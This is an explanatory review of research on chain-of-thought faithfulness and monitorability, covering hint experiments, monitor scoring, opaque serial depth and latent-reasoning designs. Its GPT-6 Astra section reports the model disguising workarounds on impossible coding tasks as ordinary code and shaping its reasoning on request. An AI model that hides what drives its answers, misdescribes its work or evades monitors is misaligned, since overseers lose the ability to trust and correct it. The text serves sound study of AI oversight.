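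Researchers disagree about what it shows when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a chain of thought would mention anything. Training rewards text that helps the model reach the right answer, such as the result of a calculation that doesn't fit into one pass. The hint is already in the prompt, so repeating it may not help. This fits well with the theorems, which explain why a model would write down intermediate results but not why it would write down what influenced it.

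*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) adds that a hint can act through the reasoning without being named in it, for example by influencing which considerations the model writes down. The paper also found that allowing models more computation when they answer raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. It concludes that a missing mention alone doesn't prove unfaithfulness. That is a fair point about how to define faithfulness, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know about the hint and can't find it in the text.

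Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines cases where a model used a clearly illogical step without admitting it. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its verified cases, which the paper takes as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. This evidence is thin, because the model also raised 40 false alarms on the other 56 questions.

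### Clues that take work to use

The hints in these studies are easy to use. A model can read "the answer is (A)" and act on it in one forward pass, so the necessity argument doesn't imply that it will mention the hint. METR tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

METR first had to rule out lucky guesses. Without any hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 16 of 52 multiple-choice questions right on a second attempt after missing them on the first, and the earlier design could count such cases as unfaithful use of a hint. METR therefore used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues, some of which stated the answer while others required a calculation or solving a brainteaser. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured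 how well each model could work out each clue without written reasoning.

In 21,272 runs, the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier studies, which required the model to acknowledge the clue. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model passes METR's test by visibly multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, even if it falsely claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream. Under the stricter standard, models were often unfaithful even on complex clues.

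METR also used o3 as a detector, giving it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was easy enough to use without written reasoning. Necessity can't explain its success on these easy clues, so the explanation must be what Korbak and colleagues call propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning. They consider propensity less dependable than necessity, since training could remove it.

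Attempts to make the models conceal their use of clues didn't change the result for hard clues, although METR says this doesn't show that models can't conceal it. The setting was also artificial because METR's prompts told the models to use the clues, which may have led them to write about the clues more. The post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* makes a similar distinction between easy and hard clues, on the grounds that a model can follow an easy clue just by repeating it.

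In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) give evidence that reasoning can be unmonitorable even when a task requires it. In one of their tasks, a model diagnoses thyroid disease from a patient's record. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then compared the model's answers with and without an attribute such as the patient's sex.

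Suppose the model gets the diagnosis right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on the attribute. If only 1% of the chains behind correct answers report its influence, the monitorability score is 0.01 divided by 0.20, or 0.05 out of a maximum of 1. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers with a necessary chain, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never reported either influence.

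These results are compatible with METR's. A diagnosis may take many written steps, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's sex affects the conclusion in a single pass. In METR's hard cases, using the clue itself took many steps. The necessity argument therefore applies to a particular factor only if processing that factor takes a lot of serial computation. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model needs many consecutive passes to process the factor, but they haven't tested this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark with a similar pattern, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue affected mainly the final response than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate reasoning.

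Bürger and colleagues' test shows that the model couldn't give the answer before it started writing. They say their result can't be due to rationalisation, in which a model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. But the test doesn't rule out that the model settled on an answer halfway through and rationalised from there.

### Changing the reasoning

Another way to test faithfulness is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two typical alterations: replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis, and inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the text, or it may have recovered from the alteration. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering a single step rarely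 matters, because chains repeat themselves and the model can get what it needs from other steps.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used a task with less redundancy. The prompt lists facts about made-up entities, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, writing down each result. For every step, the researchers worked out what the final answer would be if that step had given a different entity. They then changed the step in two separate ways, by editing its text, and by leaving the text alone and replacing the network's internal vectors at that step with vectors from a run in which the model had written the other entity.

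Editing the text changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the vectors did so in 76.9%. Placing the same vectors at a random position did so in only about 11%, so most written steps do affect the answer. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate when replacing vectors fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness by about 11 points, but part of that gap may arise because their vector replacement method misses some real effects. In their control, they replaced the vectors for the original fact in the prompt. This should nearly always change the answer, but it did so only 83% of the time. Replacing vectors in a middle layer also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later positions can still get information about the original entity from those layers.

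A perfect score on this test would show only that the model uses what it writes. A model that tracked the cups in code would pass, even though an overseer couldn't read the code. If someone changed DEBAC to another arrangement in the same code, the model would track the cups from there and give the answer the code implies.

### Measuring the monitor

Faithfulness is hard to define and harder to test, so many researchers now directly measure monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, is the main reference. As Bürger and colleagues summarise it, the overseer may be predicting what influenced an answer, what steps the model took, or a property of the output, such as whether code cheats.

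The main score in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the share of true cases the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the model that wrote the reasoning, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats it as a property of the model alone. Li, Ma and colleagues had three OpenAI models judge whether other models' analyses of security flaws in code were correct. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their majority verdict was exactly right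 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, the judges marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that hidden end-of-text characters would make a program underestimate the length of a text and then overflow its memory while copying it. The judges could see this reasoning and unanimously accepted it, but the overflow can't happen, because the copying functions stop at the same character as the function that measures length. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed with each other moderately well, so the task wasn't impossible. Judging whether a technical argument is sound is probably harder than spotting an intention to cheat, and newer models may do better. Still, the necessity argument needs a further premise, that the overseer understands the reasoning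 well enough to judge it.

A monitor may succeed without using the written reasoning. In Li and colleagues' second study, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Without such a comparison, an evaluation can't show that the chain of thought helped the monitor.

A detector with good scores can also raise many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand is bad, a detector as accurate as METR's would flag that run and about 38 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if responding to a flag takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can sometimes just have the model try again. If a human has to investigate every flag, 38 false alarms for each real case may be far too many.

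## How much reasoning can happen without being written down

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can only catch reasoning that appears there, so an overseer needs to know how much the model can compute between one readable token and the next. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a system can do between two points that a person can read.

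### Counting steps in a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure serial computation by circuit depth, the idea behind classes such as TC0. Their circuits carry numbers instead of bits. A gate can either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a well-behaved function to one number. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't clear what should count as a layer. An attention layer does more steps in series than a plain matrix multiplication, and engineers may or may not count the rescaling steps in between.

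Each gate adds 1 to the depth. Adding *n* numbers takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ steps (the logarithm rounded up), because gates can combine them in pairs, like the cup swaps. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this size limit, an enormous lookup table could replace a long computation with a shallow one.

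The person doing the calculation then marks the readable points. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt and every token the model writes. The algorithm finds the longest path between them:

1. Start at a readable point and trace back through the operations that produced it.
2. For each operation, add its own depth to the largest total among the operations that feed into it.
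3. Stop tracing wherever the path meets another readable point.
4. Do this for every readable point and take the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

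| Stage | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (one input, nothing to add) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four products) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four products) | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. If both hidden layers had eight neurons, the second layer would do 64 multiplications instead of 16, but the depth would rise only to 11, because the extra multiplications happen in parallel and each of the two sums takes one more step.

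### Gemma 3

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, the depth is at most 11,322 + 20·log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the full length of 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the bound, because ten of the layers attend to the whole text and each sums over all *T* tokens twice. The other 52 layers attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens.

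Much of this depth comes from operations that hardly count as reasoning. In a layer that attends to the whole text, 165 steps are needed whatever the text's length, and 76 of those come from four normalisation operations, which rescale vectors.

The figure is an upper bound. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that works, and a shallower one may exist. They also published a program that automates the calculation. It gives 14,856 for the same model, 27% more than the calculation by hand, because it misses some shortcuts. For instance, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could have been included in an earlier sum.

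Even an exact depth would measure only how many steps are available, not how many the trained model uses on a given question or whether it uses them for anything like planning.

The program needs only a model's architecture, so developers can compare designs before training them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. The depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower. But their example also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 versus 48) and a shorter text length (512 tokens versus 128,000), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

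### Depth by architecture

Other designs can do much deeper computation without writing anything readable. The table shows how depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the width *D* and the number of tokens *T*, leaving out constant factors. The examples use 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens.

| Design | Depth grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,800 |
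| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought with *K* steps | *K* × *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1.8 million for *K* = 1,000 |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Same as one run of the network | 1,800 |
| Black-box memory | No bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | None |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a computation can run through the whole text without going through a readable step. A latent chain of thought feeds the network's final vector back in as input at each step, whereas an ordinary chain of thought feeds back a token. Meta's Coconut method works this way. If nobody can read those vectors, all the steps count as one long opaque computation.

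Black-box memory stores vectors that the model can retrieve in later conversations. The model can read a vector, process it further and write it back, so the hidden computation behind it can grow for as long as the system runs.

A model has low opaque depth if it produces readable text often, but that text may explain very little. A text diffusion model, for example, drafts many tokens at once and then revises the draft several times. Its opaque depth is low because every draft is text. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a first draft might contain "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its guess but can't tell why.

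### A fixed rule for what counts as readable

These results depend heavily on the choice of readable points, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. An output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

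- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. This can be text, code or even images.
- Later training hasn't added outputs that lack such a meaning, such as new symbols or vectors.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.

They add that training must not send gradients back through the output, although they think the other conditions already imply this. Gradients determine how training adjusts each weight. If they flowed back through a token, training could directly reshape it into whatever is most useful to the next step, regardless of what it means to people.

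The condition about kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could take a latent-reasoning model, translate its vectors into long passages of text after every step, and translate the text back before the next step. Everything passed between steps would be text, but the text would only encode the vectors.

The NLS rule sometimes classifies reasoning differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Some models reason in "soft tokens", which are weighted mixtures of several possible next tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count these as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Under the NLS rule they are opaque, because pre-training never gave the mixtures a meaning. A model that takes 1,000 soft-token steps therefore has the depth of 1,000 forward passes under the NLS rule, but of only one under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard.

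For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width and *S* the number of tokens. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text and that the feed-forward networks and attention heads have typical sizes. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of *d* and *S* are 13 and 17. Each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the total depth is 5,160. Running all the layers twice per token doubles this to 10,320. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps before it writes anything, the depth is 5,160,000.

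### Different gates, different numbers

NLS depth can't be compared directly with the earlier figures because it is measured using gates that can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A single gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU. The small network with a depth of 9 takes only one number as input, so one gate can replace the entire network, which gives it an NLS depth of 1. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954.

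By the NLS formula, Gemma 3 27B has a depth of about 5,300, nearly the same as the 60-layer example's 5,160. The figure of 11,662 for Gemma was not calculated with that formula, so comparing it with 5,160 would wrongly suggest that Gemma is more than twice as deep.

The five-cup example shows how little a depth bound rules out. Any rearrangement of the cups fits into one 32-bit number, and one NLS gate can combine two rearrangements into one. Combining 32,768 swaps pairwise therefore takes only 15 gates in series, and the longest text Gemma 3 1B accepts is 32,768 tokens. The model's bound is 1,954, so if it loses track of the cups, its depth isn't the reason.

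Likewise, no theorem shows that a realistic dangerous plan needs a depth of more than 5,160, so a model limited to that depth might not have to write the plan down.

### Slow growth and sudden jumps

NLS depth is more useful for comparing designs. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues find that, among open-weight models, depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Using estimates of how fast training compute grows, they project that depth will increase by about 22% per year, doubling every three to four years. A developer can double it at once by switching to two loops per token, and a latent chain of thought can multiply it by a thousand.

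Many ordinary features of AI agents don't add opaque depth. An agent can summarise its own context, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents, and if it does this in text, the longest opaque path is still one forward pass. If the notes or messages are vectors, the opaque path continues through them and can span more than one forward pass.

Recurrence doesn't always add much depth either. If a step-by-step computation has a shallower equivalent, as tracking the cups does, its depth is that of the shallower one. Sheffield and colleagues apply this to Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention. Mamba usually runs one token at a time, but an equivalent parallel computation is only moderately deeper than a transformer. In recurrent networks without a shallower equivalent, depth can grow with every token.

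### What NLS depth misses

Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought drift into garbled text that no person can follow, but this doesn't change the model's NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues defined the measure this way so that developers could calculate it before training, when nobody knows how legible the text will be. As a result, a model could write its reasoning in a private code and every step would still count as readable. A low NLS depth therefore doesn't show that people can read the chain of thought, which has to be tested separately.

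The measure can also overstate the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has an unusually high NLS depth for a model of its kind. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation routines that repeat a simple calculation. Each routine adds about 100 steps, which brings the total for all the layers to about 12,200. But each routine takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so no planning can happen inside it. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They suggest that developers could argue for leaving such routines out, or that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

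Kimi-K3 is a harder case, and no clear rule separates it from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi-K3 gets its extra depth from a form of recurrent attention, which does have learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less than if the model had reached the same depth with more layers.

Depth is also a poor measure of the size of a hidden computation. Suppose a developer already runs models with deep latent reasoning and then lets hundreds of them exchange vectors instead of text. The longest path may barely change, but far more computation is now hidden. To capture size, Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking the largest number of arithmetic operations that any group of models performs without readable text in between.

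### Passing vectors from token to token

The most extreme designs have moved beyond small demonstrations. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) describes a model that writes ordinary text and passes hidden vectors along at the same time. A standard transformer discards its final vector once it has chosen a token. This model combines that vector with the chosen token and feeds both into the first layer at the next step.

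Their models have a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits of information. The vector has 1,536 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. Those bits may not all be useful, but the vector can hold far more information than a written token.

The extra computation per token is less than 1% of a forward pass. Training is harder because each position now depends on the result at the previous one, which would prevent the network from processing a whole text in parallel. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the network over the text two or three times, each time feeding in the vectors from the previous run. They do this only late in training, so a developer can start from a partly trained ordinary model.

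The models have about a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version trained on 200 billion tokens scored 67.9% on the GSM8K mathematics problems when it used the hidden channel and 64.5% when it didn't. A standard transformer trained on the same number of tokens scored 62.9%, although it used less computation in training. Before instruction tuning, the hidden channel often shortened the written reasoning. The effect was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the models had learned from examples that spell out every step.

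Wang and colleagues write that their design, the full-bandwidth transformer, adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text. With 24 layers and 1,000 written tokens, it and a standard transformer can each do about 24,000 layers of computation in series. Its NLS depth is still very high because a path can run through all 24,000 layers without passing through a token, whereas computation in the standard model has to pass through a readable token every 24 layers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes monitoring harder.

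Looped transformers can have the same problem in a less obvious form. A looped model that runs its layers eight times per token seems to have an opaque path of only eight loops. But language models also cache the keys and values from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Normally, each loop has its own slot in the cache and reads only what it stored for earlier tokens.

Suppose the designers save memory by providing only four slots. The fifth loop then overwrites the first loop's slot. On the next token, the first loop reads what the fifth loop stored, so it starts with four extra loops of processing already done. Each token adds another four. After 1,000 tokens, an opaque path can be about 4,000 loops long, although the model runs at most eight loops per token. Sheffield and colleagues classify looped models with this kind of cache as having very high depth that grows with every token,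 which an overseer can't rule out by knowing only the number of loops.

If reasoning moves into vectors, overseers could try to read the vectors. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from a network's internal state. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima tested probes on a looped model with 2.3 million parameters, using a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. The probes scored perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes that saw only the input's embedding. The probes had probably detected the leak in the input, so their scores are not evidence that they could read what the loops computed. The model is tiny, but the result shows why such experiments need controls.

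### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference comes from Astra writing less. Its chains are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often leave out information the monitor needs. The gap narrows when both models write long chains.

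The length of a chain of thought does not fully explain how easy it is to monitor. In one test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in its chain of thought did not rely on that opinion, even when the chain was long. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to describe it as bypassing a constraint. However, Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's.

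Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute had both models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning and measured a time horizon for each, based on how long the problems take people. The time horizon was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The necessity argument, that models have to write out hard reasoning, therefore applies to fewer tasks for Astra than for Sol.

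A person works through a problem mostly one step at a time, while a forward pass can try many approaches in parallel or recall a known result, so a half-hour horizon doesn't imply half an hour of hidden step-by-step thought. Horizons also depend on how hard a model tries. Sheffield and colleagues raise this problem about *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper that estimates such horizons for leading models. They say a model told to answer at once may not make the effort to solve a problem it could solve without writing.

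OpenAI also tested how well the models could follow instructions about how to write the chain, such as alternating between capital and lower-case letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about something else while answering a trivia question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Overseers worry that a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

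However, a trivia question takes little serial computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. This would be expected if hard problems still require the model to write out its reasoning, but Astra could also lack a skill that a later model might acquire.

Whether Astra's architecture has anything to do with these changes is uncertain. Outsiders have only a few statements to go on:

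| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Architecture did not cause the increase in control over the chain | OpenAI is "quite confident" of this |
| Astra loops some of its layers | Press reports |
| Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors | A possibility raised by Sheffield and colleagues |
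| Astra shares cache slots between loops | Speculation |

Pachocki's statement makes a latent chain of thought with thousands of steps very unlikely if the "computation graph" covers everything between readable tokens. If it covers only the computation for one token, the statement doesn't rule out a path that runs from token to token through a shared cache. Nothing public shows that Astra has such a cache.

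The possible two- or threefold increase in depth depends on a guess about how deep the earlier models were. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth and still be much deeper than the model it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability, but that the cause is unclear.

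OpenAI's denial covers only Astra's control over its chain of thought, which OpenAI says increased especially during reinforcement learning. The company doesn't say the same about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. It reports that the two are correlated, but the architecture could still have contributed to one and not the other.

Depth alone is a poor explanation for the longer horizon, which grew almost ninefold while depth grew only threefold, even by the higher guess. A modest increase in depth could have a large effect, but better training could also have taught the model to use more of the depth it had. Developers need architecture figures to spot possible problems before training starts, and behavioural tests to find problems that the architecture gave no reason to expect.

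Outsiders could learn more about how much reasoning goes unwritten if developers published more. Redwood Research proposes that companies share evidence about how their architectures and training methods affect monitorability, and give independent experts the unredacted results. The experts would run their own experiments and report publicly, for example every six months. Their reviews would also cover internal prototypes near the frontier.

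A company could disclose a useful depth figure without revealing its model's design. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting the depth as a multiple of that of a model whose architecture is public, with both calculated the same way. OpenAI's comparison doesn't do this, because GPT-4's architecture is also secret.
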